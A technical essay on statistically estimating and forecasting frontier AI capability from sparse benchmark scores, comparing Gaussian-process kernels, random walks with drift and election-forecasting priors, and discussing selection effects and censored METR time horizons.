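When scores are exact, the other eight don't affect the exponential kernel's estimate, because scores outside the gap add nothing once capability at its two endpoints is known. The squared-exponential kernel does use them. Adding only GPT-4o, released 74 days after Claude 3 Opus, changes the weights on the three deviations to 0.46, 1.47 and −1.00. Two exact scores so close together show the slope at the end of the gap, and the kernel projects that slope backwards. An undetected 1-point error in GPT-4o's score would then move the estimate for a date 250 days earlier by 1 point in the opposite direction.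 With Epoch's error sizes in N, the weights shrink to 0.36, 0.59 and −0.15. Treating scores as exact is therefore much riskier with a very smooth kernel than with a jagged one.

### Choosing the length scale and variance

The usual method picks the values of *ℓ* and *σ* under which the observed scores are most probable. The log of that probability, the marginal likelihood, is

**−½(y − m)ᵀ(K + N)⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log |K + N| − (*n*/2) log 2π**

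The first term penalises a kernel under which the observed deviations are improbable. The second, which involves the determinant of K + N, penalises a kernel so flexible that it could fit almost any scores. The third is a constant.

An example in *Regression* shows how the length scale and noise trade off. The data come from a process with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Fixing the length scale at 0.3 lowers the best-fitting noise to 0.00005, and the curve bends sharply to meet every point. Fixing it at 3 raises the noise to 0.89, and the curve misses most of the movement. The marginal likelihood is clearly higher at the true values. But *Gaussian Processes*, the guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that the search can settle on a high-noise solution even when a better one exists, and advises repeating it from several starting values. With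 ten scores, it is safer to take N from Epoch's intervals than to estimate the noise as well.

Even with the noise level fixed, the ten scores provide little information about the length scale. The next table uses the exponential kernel, treats the scores as exact, and takes the least-squares line as the mean function. For each length scale, it lists the best-fitting prior standard deviation, the probability of the scores relative to their probability in the one-year row, and the estimate for the middle of the gap.

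| Length scale | Best-fitting *σ* (points) | Relative fit | Mid-gap estimate | Its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 | 0.5 | 125.6 | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 0.9 | 126.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 3.9 | 1 | 126.2 | 2.6 |
| 2 years | 5.1 | 0.8 | 126.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 10.8 | 0.3 | 126.3 | 2.4 |

Length scales across a fortyfold range fit within a factor of about three of one another, partly because the record is short. A squared-exponential curve crosses its mean on the way up once every 2π length scales on average (Rasmussen and Williams). With a half-year length scale, that is once every 3.1 years, which is the length of the whole table. The table would then cover about one fluctuation, which is too few to estimate their typical duration well.

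Clustering makes this worse because eight of the nine gaps between releases are between 49 and 122 days, so neighbouring scores mostly show how far capability moves in three or four months. Over periods much shorter than the length scale, an exponential-kernel process moves like a random walk with *q* = 2*σ*²/*ℓ*. The scores constrain that ratio better than they constrain *σ* or *ℓ* separately. The ratio is 26 in the two-year row and 23 in the ten-year row, close to the best-fitting *q* of 25 for the random walk with drift.

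The trade-off also explains why the last two columns barely change. A longer length scale comes with a larger prior variance, and their effects nearly cancel inside a gap with scores at both ends, but not past the last score.

The alternative to picking one row is to put priors on *ℓ* and *σ* and average over their possible values. *Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors* (2020) argues for this in its title. With so few scores, though, the posterior for the length scale stays close to the prior. If the prior makes a two-year length scale four times as likely as a six-month one, the posterior still makes it about three times as likely.

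### Constant means, rising means and jumps

*The Kernel Cookbook* says the kernel determines almost all of how a Gaussian process generalises. For a series that climbs 35 points in three years, the mean function can matter just as much. Rasmussen and Williams usually set it to zero to keep the notation simple. If a modeller does the same for raw ECI scores, with the exponential kernel and a half-year length scale, the estimate for September 2023 is 67% of 126.4, or about 84 points, even though the scores on either side are 125.8 and 126.9.

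A constant mean equal to the average of the ten scores, 143.0, is better but still wrong. The two scores on either side of the gap are on average 16.6 points below it. The exponential kernel keeps 67% of that deviation in the middle of the gap, so the curve rises to 131.9 there. The squared-exponential kernel keeps 109%, so the curve dips to 124.9, below both scores. With the least-squares line as the mean, the average deviation is only 1.1 points, because GPT-4 is 6.7 points above the line and Claude 3 Opus is 4.5 below it. The exponential kernel then gives 126.0 and the squared-exponential 126.4.

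Choosing the length scale by marginal likelihood can partly fix the constant mean's problem. Under the exponential kernel, the marginal likelihood is about 60 times higher for a ten-year length scale than for a half-year one, because the model now has to treat the steady climb as one slow departure from the average. The mid-gap estimate returns to 126.4, but its standard deviation is 4.1 points, compared with 2.4 to 3.0 for the rising mean, because the process has to allow for large swings to explain the climb. The rising mean's band is slightly too narrow, since this calculation treats the line as known rather than estimated from the same ten scores. Adding a linear kernel would include the line's uncertainty.

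Researchers outside AI have added Gaussian processes to the kind of model that produces the ECI. *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* (2025) estimates people's changing traits from their answers to graded questions, and models each trait's path over time with a Gaussian process. The prior distribution is the same at every date, which the paper presents as a way to keep measurements comparable. Applied unchanged to the AI frontier, that prior would give the best systems of 2023 and 2026 the same expected ability. An AI version would need a rising mean, or a kernel such as the random walk's.

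A smooth kernel can overshoot at a sudden jump even when the mean is reasonable. Suppose, as an invented example, that four exact scores arrive six months apart, the first two 5 points below a constant mean and the last two 5 points above it. With a half-year length scale, the squared-exponential estimate is 6.7 points below the mean midway between the two low scores and 6.7 points above it midway between the two high ones. The curve climbs so steeply through the jump that it overshoots, adding a trough and a peak that no score supports. Midway between the high scores, the exponential kernel gives an estimate 4.4 points above the mean, and the random walk gives one 5 points above.

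A jump also distorts the fit at other dates. A stationary kernel has one variance and one length scale throughout, so the flexibility needed to fit the jump applies to the quiet years too. One remedy is to put the jump in the mean function. Separate lines for releases before o1-preview and for those from o1-preview onward fit so closely that little variation remains for the Gaussian process to model, but they require choosing the date of the break.

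*Time-partitioning Gaussian Process Mixture Model* (2026) estimates the breaks instead. It divides the series into regimes and forecasts from the last one, using at most that regime's last 150 observations. It averages these forecasts over 500 posterior draws, each with its own final regime. If o1-preview began a new regime of AI progress, the table has only seven observations from it, which is very little data for estimating a separate kernel.

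### Averages of nearby scores

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the scores plus a contribution from the mean function. Simpler smoothers are also weighted sums, so their weights can be compared directly with those of the Gaussian process. An average over a time window gives equal weight to every score within a fixed time of the date being estimated. An exponentially weighted average uses only past scores, with weights that halve over a chosen half-life. Local regression fits a separate straight line to the scores nearest each date. The table shows what each does on 6 September 2023.

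| Method | Scores used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average within 90 days | None | None |
| Average within 180 days | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | 126.4 |
| Average of the four nearest | GPT-4 to o1-preview | 129.4 |
| Straight line through the four nearest | GPT-4 to o1-preview | 127.0 |
| Exponentially weighted average | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| Gaussian process, exponential kernel, rising mean | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | 126.0 |

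In the middle of the gap, a window of less than 176 days on each side contains no scores. A window just wide enough to cover the gap is too wide elsewhere. When centred on o1, it averages o1-preview with o3, although their scores are 11 points apart.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies this kind of window to AI benchmarks. It tracks how well each benchmark still separates systems by measuring the spread of scores among systems released within a fixed time of each date, and it treats a benchmark as saturated when the spread falls to zero. But the spread can also be small because the window contains only two or three similar systems, so a sparse period can look like saturation. Judging saturation therefore requires both the spread and the number of systems in each window.

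Averaging a fixed number of neighbours always produces an estimate, but it uses more distant scores where data are sparse. The four nearest scores to 1 January 2026 all lie within 147 days. For September 2023, the fourth-nearest is o1-preview, 372 days later. No score in the table comes before GPT-4, so the extra neighbours are all later and higher, and they raise the average by 3 points. Fitting a line reduces this bias because it allows for the slope. The fit gives weights of 0.56 to GPT-4, 0.23 to Claude 3 Opus, 0.16 to GPT-4o and 0.05 to o1-preview.

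Gaussian processes can also use only nearby observations. *Time-partitioning Gaussian Process Mixture Model* compares its method with a local Gaussian process that starts from the 10 observations nearest each date and adds more until it has 60. The AI table has only 10 observations, so the starting set would already include all of them.

The exponentially weighted average does not include Claude 3 Opus until that system's release date, so it stays at 125.8 throughout the gap whatever the half-life. It also lags behind a rising series. With a half-life of 180 days, it is 154 on GPT-5.5 Pro's release date, 7 points below that system's score, because the scores in it are on average 162 days old.

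A Gaussian process can fall back on a prior guess when the scores are distant, because its weights can add up to less than one and the mean function supplies the rest. All these averages have weights that always add up to one, so they never use a prior guess, however distant the scores are.

The second difference is how they handle clusters. Midway between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, an average of the two scores is 159.6. If the five near-identical versions of GPT-5.5 Pro imagined earlier had come out on the same day, an average of all six scores would be 160.7. A Gaussian process uses K to account for the repetition among the five versions, and with nearly exact scores and the random-walk kernel its estimate stays at 159.6. If the scores are noisy and their errors independent, the extra versions make the estimate of capability on that day more precise, so the five together get slightly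 more weight than one version would. Errors shared by all five would remove most of that benefit, provided N includes them.

Individual benchmarks provide even less data to average than the ECI does. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) collected 1,552 record-setting improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, fewer than four per benchmark on average and no more than 13 on any one. A comparison between its forecasts and moving averages was planned, but good moving averages were hard to construct from so few results.

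## Whether the estimate reverts to the prior when evaluations are scarce

When there are no new scores, some trend models return to their prior and others continue from the last score. A Gaussian process can do either, depending on its kernel and mean function. A random walk, for example, is a Gaussian process that continues from the last score.

### The answer model by model

The table describes each model's behaviour as time passes after the last score.

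| Model | Central estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary Gaussian process, constant mean | Returns to the constant | Rises to the prior standard deviation and stops there |
| Stationary Gaussian process, linear mean | Returns to the line | Rises to the prior standard deviation, plus any uncertainty about the line |
| Random walk | Stays at the last estimated level | Variance grows in proportion to time, without limit |
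| Random walk with drift | Rises from the last estimated level at the drift rate | Grows without limit, and faster if the drift is also an estimate |
| Local linear trend | Continues at the last estimated slope | Grows without limit, eventually with the cube of time |
| Fixed curve | Follows its formula | Covers errors in the parameters but not a change of shape |

Only the stationary Gaussian processes revert to the prior in both columns, but the other models still depend on prior assumptions. A random walk with drift set in advance continues from the last level but rises at the rate set by the prior. A fixed curve's formula is part of the prior, and the estimate always follows that formula, however many scores there are.

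Ambrogioni (2023), in *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes*, defines mean reversion as a limit. As the time *τ* since a known value grows, the expected value given that observation approaches the expected value without it:

**E[*f*(*t*) | *f*(*t* − *τ*)] → E[*f*(*t*)] as *τ* → ∞**

With a stationary kernel, the estimate reverts to the prior far from any evaluations if the total area under the kernel's correlation curve is finite. This holds for the exponential, Matérn and squared-exponential kernels, but not for periodic kernels, whose correlations never fade.

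*Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), a tutorial, notes that the data determine the estimate between observations and the prior mean determines it away from them. *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials* (2016), a paper on molecular simulation, shows the variance returning towards the prior's outside the range of the data. The variance returns faster than the estimate. With an exponential kernel and a length scale of half a year, half of the last score's deviation from the prior mean remains after 126 days, while the variance is at 75% of the prior's. After a year, 14% of the deviation remains and the variance is at 98%.

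### Parameters that stay near the prior without any gap

An estimate can also stay close to the prior when there is no gap in the scores, if the scores contain little information about a parameter such as the drift of a random walk. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the drift is 8 points a year with a standard deviation of 1, and process variation *q* is 9 (invented figures). If the scores are exact, the ten-row table gives a drift of 11.4 with a standard error of 1.7. The usual weighted average gives the scores 26% of the weight, so the posterior is 8.9 with a standard deviation of 0.86.

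The estimated drift of an exact walk depends only on its first and last scores, so the posterior would still be 8.9 if companies had released a new leading system every week for those three years and Epoch had scored all of them without error.

Extra testing can therefore fill a gap without helping with a parameter like this one. The date of infinite ability in Moss's model of METR's data had the same problem. (The shrinkage of individual scores towards a central value is separate again, because it happens before anyone fits a trend.)

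A Gaussian process forecast usually returns to the mean function because there are no later scores. How fast it returns depends on the length scale, which ten scores barely identify.

### A forecast from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 133 days after GPT-5.5 Pro, the last model in the table, so forecasts can be compared with Astra's score. The forecasts below are calculated directly from Epoch AI's July scores, with GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3 taken as exact and all later releases ignored.

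For the Gaussian process, take an exponential kernel with a length scale of half a year and a constant mean of 143.0, the average of the ten scores. GPT-5.5 Pro is 18.3 points above that mean. After 133 days the kernel keeps e^(−133/182.5), or 48%, of the deviation:

**forecast = 143.0 + 0.48 × 18.3 = 151.8**

Over 133 days, the plain random walk stays at 161.3. Adding the drift across the whole table, 11.4 points a year, raises the estimate by 4.2 points. Using the drift since o1-preview, 15.8 points a year, raises it by 5.7.

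| Model | Forecast | Standard deviation | Shortfall against 167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, constant mean | 151.8 | 8.2 | 15.2 |
| Random walk, no drift | 161.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Random walk, drift from the whole table | 165.5 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random walk, drift since o1-preview | 167.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Epoch AI reported 167 for GPT-6 Astra in a later edition of the index. The Gaussian process had forecast a capability between those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were both more than nine months old by then.

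Each standard deviation uses the process variation that best fits the same scores, and the last two include the uncertainty in the drift. The plain walk needs a *q* of about 70, compared with 25 for the walk with whole-table drift, because it can only produce a steady climb through a run of upward random steps. The Gaussian process needs a prior standard deviation of 9.4 points for a similar reason. Models that fit past scores poorly have wide intervals here, and all four 95% intervals contain 167.

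One result is too few to rank the trend models, and its own error may be several points. The change of edition also matters a little, because it moved GPT-5.5 Pro's score, from which every forecast starts. Choosing a record-setter as the test case favours trend models that predict growth.

The choice of date matters even more. Epoch AI's September data include three strong systems released during the 133 days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (162.5), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (161.6). Only Claude Fable 5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 Pro. The next table repeats the forecasts with the September scores and compares those forecasts with the best score available on three dates.

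| Date | Best available score | Gaussian process, constant mean | No drift | Whole-table drift | Drift since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June (Claude Fable 5) | 162.5 | 157.5 | 161.7 | 163.2 | 163.8 |
| 24 July (Claude Opus 5) | 162.5 | 154.3 | 161.7 | 164.6 | 165.8 |
| 3 September (GPT-6 Astra) | 167 | 152.0 | 161.7 | 165.9 | 167.6 |

Whole-table drift gives the closest forecast in June, by less than a tenth of a point, the plain walk does in July, and drift since o1-preview does in September. The constant-mean Gaussian process is the least accurate on all three dates. This is more informative than which model comes first, but the three dates share a starting point, so they amount to much less than three separate tests.

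The exact match of 167.0 also depends partly on hindsight. By April 2026 forecasters knew that progress had sped up with the first reasoning systems, so starting the drift at o1-preview was reasonable. Other reasonable starting points give different forecasts, with 166.3 from o1, 168.0 from Gemini 3 Pro and 170.5 from GPT-5.4 Pro. Someone who already knows Astra's score can pick the start date that reproduces it. A forecaster in September 2024, when the window opens, would have had only one score in it, too few to estimate a drift. A local linear trend avoids choosing a start date, but the faster it lets the slope change, the more its forecast depends on the last few scores.

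The Gaussian process does much better when its mean function is a line instead of a constant. The least-squares line through the ten scores is at 158.9 on GPT-5.5 Pro's release date and 163.6 on Astra's. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.4 points above the line, and the forecast adds 48% of that, or 1.1 points, to the line's value on Astra's date, which gives 164.7. The kernel, length scale and scores are unchanged, so the new mean alone moved the forecast by 13 points.

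Estimating the constant from the scores corrects the prior's level but doesn't help, because the model still assumes that the level is constant. Ambrogioni shows that adding a constant with infinite prior variance to an ordinary kernel produces an estimate of the mean that isn't pulled towards a prior value. For the ten scores, that estimate is 140.7, lower than the simple average because the isolated early scores carry more weight. The forecast falls to 150.6.

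### A curve that flattens after the last evaluation

A fitted curve that appears to level off after the last score supports the conclusion that progress has slowed only if the curve does level off, the scores cause it to, and the curve describes how capability changed.

Whether the estimate levels off depends on the model. It goes flat under a plain random walk and turns downwards under a Gaussian process with a constant mean. It keeps climbing if the random walk has drift or the Gaussian process has a rising mean. All of these models use the same ten scores, so the differences come from the choice of model.

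All the scores come from before the bend, so none of them can be evidence for it. Under the constant-mean Gaussian process, a higher last score even makes the predicted slowdown sharper, which is backwards. With the exponential kernel, the curve starts to fall at a rate equal to the last score's deviation from the mean divided by the length scale, here 18.3 ÷ 0.5, or about 37 points a year. If GPT-5.5 Pro had scored ten points higher and the mean had stayed at 143.0, that rate would have been about 57 points a year.

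The curve is also an average over many possible paths, and individual paths can look different from it. Under the plain walk with *q* = 70, the average on 3 September is 161.3, but about one path in eight is above 167. A flat average means that a rise and a fall are equally likely under the model, not that capability is predicted to stand still.

The conclusion could still be true, but only scores from the period itself can support it. The scores available in late July 2026 gave it weak support. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had both scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, and the best available system was 2.1 points below the forecast from whole-table drift. That shortfall was smaller than the forecast's standard deviation that far ahead, which was about 2.6 points, and Astra's score reversed the evidence 41 days later.

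For the same reason, a curve that keeps rising after the last score, as it does under a fixed line or a random walk with drift, doesn't show that progress has continued.

### Deliberate reversion in election forecasts

Reverting to a prior makes sense when the prior contains information about the date in question. *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (Linzer, 2013) applies this idea by combining opinion polls with a forecast based on economic and political conditions. It tests the method on the 2008 US presidential election.

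The data resemble AI evaluations in some ways. Pollsters published 1,731 state polls but concentrated on the closest states, and on many days a given state had none. Florida had 113 polls in all, while Indiana had six between May and August. Polls also contain error, and public opinion changes between polls.

For each state and day, the model adds a state effect to a national effect that is the same in every state. The sum is on the log-odds scale, which keeps vote shares between 0 and 100%. Both effects follow random walks, but the walks run backwards from Election Day. The state effect begins from a prior centred on the historical forecast *h*:

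**state effect on Election Day ~ Normal(log-odds of *h*, *s*²)**

Each earlier day's effect equals the next day's plus a random change. The national effect is fixed at zero on Election Day, so any lead or deficit that all states share relative to the forecast has to disappear by then.

After the latest poll, the estimate therefore moves towards the historical forecast as Election Day approaches. How far it moves depends on how long is left. In a simplified version with one state and no national effect, let *e* be the standard deviation of the error in the current polling average, *σ* that of daily movement in opinion, and *D* the number of days left. Then

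**weight on the prior = (*e*² + *σ*²*D*) ÷ (*e*² + *σ*²*D* + *s*²)**

With invented values of 1 point for *e*, 0.3 for *σ* and 5 for *s*, the prior has 32% of the weight 120 days before the election and 6% a week before it.

Linzer took the historical forecast from a model fitted to 15 earlier elections. Its late version uses economic growth, the president's approval rating and the number of terms the governing party has served. An early version forecast 56.8% of the two-party vote for Obama and the late version forecast 54.3%, but he received 53.7%.

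For much of the campaign, the polls were wrong in the other direction, showing Obama below his eventual result in most states. Two months before the election, the Florida polls had him below both the historical forecast and the final result, so reversion raised the Florida forecast and made it more accurate. In Indiana, the historical forecast was 5.5 points too low, and the polls put Obama slightly above it. The shared national deficit disappeared in the model by Election Day, which moved the Indiana forecast up, away from the state's prior and towards the actual result.

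Across all states, the late historical forecast missed by 2.6 points on average. Adding polls up to Election Day reduced the average miss to 1.4 points. Linzer also tried a cruder prior, each state's average Democratic vote over the previous four elections. It missed by 4.2 points on its own and also by 1.4 with all the polls added. The prior mattered early in the campaign but hardly at all by the end, as expected when data arrive steadily.

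The Economist's forecast for the 2020 election used the same design. *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) describes a model that uses a prediction from economic and political conditions as the Election Day prior and runs a random walk back from it. The model adds error terms for polls that are wrong in the same direction across states. When applied to 2016, it still overrated Hillary Clinton in important Midwestern states because the state polls there had failed. A sensible prior didn't cancel the error the polls shared, though the extra error terms made the model less overconfident than a simple average of polls.

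Linzer's prior applies to one future date and comes from earlier elections rather than the polls being modeled, whereas the constant mean of 143.0 applies to every date and comes from averaging the series. An AI forecaster could copy Linzer's design by placing a prior on capability at the start of 2027, perhaps based on planned computing power, and running a random walk back from there to the latest score. But the forecaster would have no set of 15 earlier AI frontiers from which to learn how accurate such a prior is.

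### Reversion to an outdated prior

Ambrogioni objects to reversion as a default and gives the example of a girl with very high grades in primary school. A forecast of her college results should assume that she will probably stay above average rather than drift back to the average of all students. More generally, without further information, the present value is a better guess about the future than a long-run average.

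The objection is particularly strong when scores are rising. The ten scores average 143.0, almost exactly the score of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. A Gaussian process that reverts to this average forecasts that the best systems of 2027 will be about as capable as o1. Reverting to any average of past scores has the same problem while progress continues.

A rising mean can also go out of date. Epoch's trend line for record-setting systems without reasoning would reach only about 145 by September 2026. Using that line as the mean function with the half-year exponential kernel gives a forecast of about 154 for Astra, which is hardly better than the forecast with a constant mean. The line described the frontier reasonably well until reasoning systems appeared, and reverting to it assumes that their gains were temporary.

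Ambrogioni proposes kernels that are stationary but don't revert. The simplest is minus the distance between two dates, −|*t* − *t*′|, which describes a random walk with no starting point and infinite prior variance. A smoother version, the Smooth Walk kernel, multiplies that distance by a function that softens its sharp corner:

***s*(*t*, *t*′) = −(*t* − *t*′) × tanh((*t* − *t*′)/*ℓ*)**

In a test on stock prices, three kernels of this kind had forecast losses (lower is better) between 3.9 and 10.3, compared with 74 to 76 for the squared-exponential and two Matérn kernels. Stock prices are a favourable test because they behave much like a random walk. For AI scores, these kernels would avoid the return to 143, but their estimates eventually level off. They would still need a drift term to forecast continued progress.

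### Four checks for dependence on the prior

#### Plot the prior alone

*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods*, a 2018 review, advises that the mean function and kernel should reflect what the modeller already believes about the curve. Plotting the prior before adding any scores shows whether they do. For the constant-mean Gaussian process, the plot is a flat line at 143.0 with a 95% band from about 125 to 161 on every date, so GPT-4's score is as likely in 2027 as in 2023 under this prior. Curves sampled from the prior also fall by more than ten points between two dates 133 days apart about 15% of the time. Few people who follow AI would accept either assumption.

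#### Vary the prior

The next table repeats the forecast for 3 September 2026 with different length scales and both mean functions, using the exponential kernel and the July scores.

| Length scale | Constant mean | Linear mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 147.3 | 164.1 |
| 6 months | 151.8 | 164.7 |
| 1 year | 155.7 | 165.2 |
| 2 years | 158.3 | 165.6 |
| 10 years | 160.6 | 165.9 |

The constant-mean forecast moves by 13 points and the linear-mean forecast by less than 2, because GPT-5.5 Pro is far from the constant and close to the line. Over the same range of length scales, the linear-mean estimate for the middle of the 2023 gap moves by 0.7 points, so a model that passes this check inside the record can fail it beyond the last score. Agreement within a column isn't enough either, because someone who varied only the length scale under the linear mean would think the forecast robust.

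Heidemanns and colleagues acknowledge that their election model is sensitive to its priors because it estimates many parameters from relatively few polls. Linzer varied the prior's precision, 1 ÷ *s*², and checked how often the 90% intervals contained the state results. With a precision of 10 for the early forecast and 20 for the late one, the intervals contained between 80% and 90% of the results until the last two weeks. Near an even split, those precisions correspond to prior standard deviations of about 8 and 6 percentage points. Precisions above 20 made the intervals misleadingly narrow.

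#### Hide a run of releases and predict them

Hiding one release in the middle of the record is too easy a test. With GPT-5's score hidden, the constant-mean Gaussian process predicts 149.2 for its release date, only 0.8 points too low, because the o3 and Gemini 3 Pro scores on either side keep the curve high. Hiding the last three scores is a harder test. The next table shows forecasts of those scores from GPT-5's release date, with each model fitted to the first seven scores and both Gaussian processes using the half-year exponential kernel.

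| Model | Gemini 3 Pro (scored 153.4) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.9) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, constant mean | 144.3 | 140.9 | 139.9 |
| Gaussian process, linear mean | 152.4 | 155.3 | 156.7 |
| Random walk, no drift | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Random walk, drift from all seven scores | 152.8 | 155.8 | 157.1 |
| Random walk, drift since o1-preview | 154.4 | 159.0 | 161.1 |

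The constant-mean forecast falls while the scores rise, and it ends 21 points too low. The linear-mean Gaussian process and the walk with drift from all seven scores stay within half a point of each other, so choosing between them matters far less here than including a rising trend. However, the three hidden scores come from one stretch of rapid progress, and a model that did well on it could do badly in a slower one.

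Election forecasters can repeat this check more often. Linzer simulated the 2008 campaign from 16 weeks before the vote, refitting the model every two weeks with only the polls available by then, and compared the forecasts with the results in the 50 states. Heidemanns and colleagues cross-validated their model on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections.

#### Compare posterior with prior variance

The ratio of posterior to prior variance shows how much the scores have reduced the uncertainty on a given date. A ratio close to 100% means that the uncertainty band is almost as wide as the prior's. For the exponential kernel with a half-year length scale and exact scores, the ratio is zero on a release date, 75% in the middle of the 2023 gap and 77% on 3 September 2026.

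The same ratio can be calculated for parameters. In the drift example, the posterior variance was 74% of the prior variance, which could happen even with a score for every week. A plot of the fitted curve alone would hide this dependence on the prior, because the curve would run through all the scores.

The ratio can't be used to detect a bad mean function, because the variance formula doesn't use the mean. It is 77% for both the constant and the linear mean, even though their forecasts for Astra are 13 points apart. The ratio is also uninformative for Ambrogioni's kernels. Their prior variance is infinite, so the ratio is zero on every date, even decades after the last score.

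## When missing evaluations are not missing at random

The trend models covered so far use scores and their dates but ignore why some scores exist and others don't. That is safe only under an assumption that statisticians call missing at random:

**P(which scores appear | capability, observed data) = P(which scores appear | observed data)**

Under this assumption, whether and when a score appears adds no information about capability beyond the trend model's other data. The choice of which systems to test can still depend on those data. If METR tests a system because it did well on other benchmarks, and the trend model includes those results, the model doesn't need to account for METR's choice. If METR tests it because the developer privately described it as a big advance, the choice is itself evidence of high capability, and a model that doesn't account for it will tend to be wrong about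 the systems METR did not test.

### Releases that wait for a good result

Suppose a forecaster expects a developer's next system to be 5 points better than its last, with a standard deviation of 3 (these numbers are invented). The system is due in March, but the developer doesn't release it that month. A smoother that doesn't account for the delay still estimates a gain of 5 points.

If the developer releases only systems that gain at least 3 points, a delay means the gain was below 3. The part of the bell curve below 3 has an average of 1.2, so the estimated gain should drop from 5 points to 1.2. But if the developer instead holds back systems that gain more than 7 points for extra safety testing, the estimate should rise to 8.8. The same delay can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on the developer's release rule, which outsiders rarely know.

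The same question applies to the 352 days after GPT-4. Rivals released weaker systems in that time, which shows that they were falling short but not what OpenAI had in development.

### Which systems and tasks get tested

METR warns that its time horizons are not a complete record of the most capable systems. It has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations used to assess risks from autonomous AI. Running the tests and checking for cheating typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR publishes a system's horizon once the system is public and METR is confident in the estimate. Requiring confidence in the estimate breaks the missing-at-random assumption if the strongest systems are the hardest to estimate. In early September 2026, METR listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent systems without a horizon.

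A newly released system's rivals can also lack scores. When GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, appeared in September, the software developer Willison noted that Claude Fable 5 had no published result on it. A chart of the best scores on that date would show Astra's lead over the tested systems, which could be larger than its lead over all systems.

Tasks can also be missing within a single evaluation. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a professional-work benchmark. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. Since those nine are only 9/122 of the benchmark, Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on them than on the other tasks to close the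 gap, so the exclusion is unlikely to explain Astra's whole lead.

The choice of tasks can have a much larger effect when users make it. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve its models. With equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks, the average success rate would be 52%. If researchers learned to hand over four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

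### Why records are too high

Choosing the highest score tends to select one that is too high by chance, whether the choice is among several settings of one system or among several systems. If ten systems have equal capability and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score is 3.1 points too high on average.

Equally capable systems also keep setting records by chance. The second system tested has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of being the best so far, and so on. Ten systems produce 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9 records on average. The first score is automatically a record, so about two more follow on average without any progress.

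In the next example, capability rises steadily by 12 points a year, and the errors are the same as before. The table below compares one scored release every three months with one every month, after each pattern has reached a steady state.

| Scored releases | New records a year | Average step between records | Excess of the best score over true capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 3.4 | 3.5 points | 0.2 points |
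| Every month | 6.1 | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

More frequent testing nearly doubles the number of records although capability rises at the same rate. Some of the short leads since GPT-4 may also be due to more frequent testing, so the number of new leaders is a poor measure of the pace of progress.

The slope of the record series is much less sensitive, because a constant excess raises the whole series equally. A switch from quarterly to monthly testing adds about 0.8 points once, so 12 points of real progress in a year could appear as 12.8. A fall in measurement error would have the opposite effect, because luck would inflate later records less than earlier ones.

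### All systems, one developer or only the records

Fitting the trend to every system avoids selecting for lucky scores, but it makes the trend depend on which kinds of system developers release. If companies start releasing a small, cheap version 10 points below each flagship, the average new system becomes 5 points worse while the best is unchanged. A model fitted to all systems needs to account for size or product line, or this change in the mix of releases will look like a setback.

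A single developer's flagship models are easier to compare with one another, but their trend also reflects the developer gaining or losing ground on its rivals. Suppose a company was 6 points behind the frontier a year ago and has since caught up, while the frontier rose by 14 points. The company's own systems improved by 20 points, so its trend line is 43% steeper than the frontier's, even if the frontier's pace never changed. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up in this way.

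Record-setting scores show most directly how good the best tested system was. Poleg's public dashboard plots the running maximum of METR's horizons for 26 systems, a curve that can never fall. A release that doesn't beat the record leaves the curve flat, just as a month with no release does, so fitting a trend model only to the records hides the difference. It also leaves out near-misses, which could help check whether the current record was lucky.

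### A time horizon of at least 16 hours

METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Statisticians call such a value censored, because the test gives only a lower bound on the true number. The exact value is missing because the system is strong, so the missing information depends on capability.

We can calculate the effect on a trend from the rounded horizons Lee gives for the leading systems from o1 onwards: 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), 6 hours for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Mythos Preview followed in April. The next table shows straight-line fits to the logarithm of the horizon, with equal weights and errors of half a doubling, roughly matching METR's usual error bars.

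| Treatment of Mythos Preview | Doubling time | Trend in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 3.49 months | 41 hours |
| Treat it as exactly 16 hours | 3.46 months | 43 hours |
| Treat 16 hours as a lower bound | 3.27 months | 52 hours |

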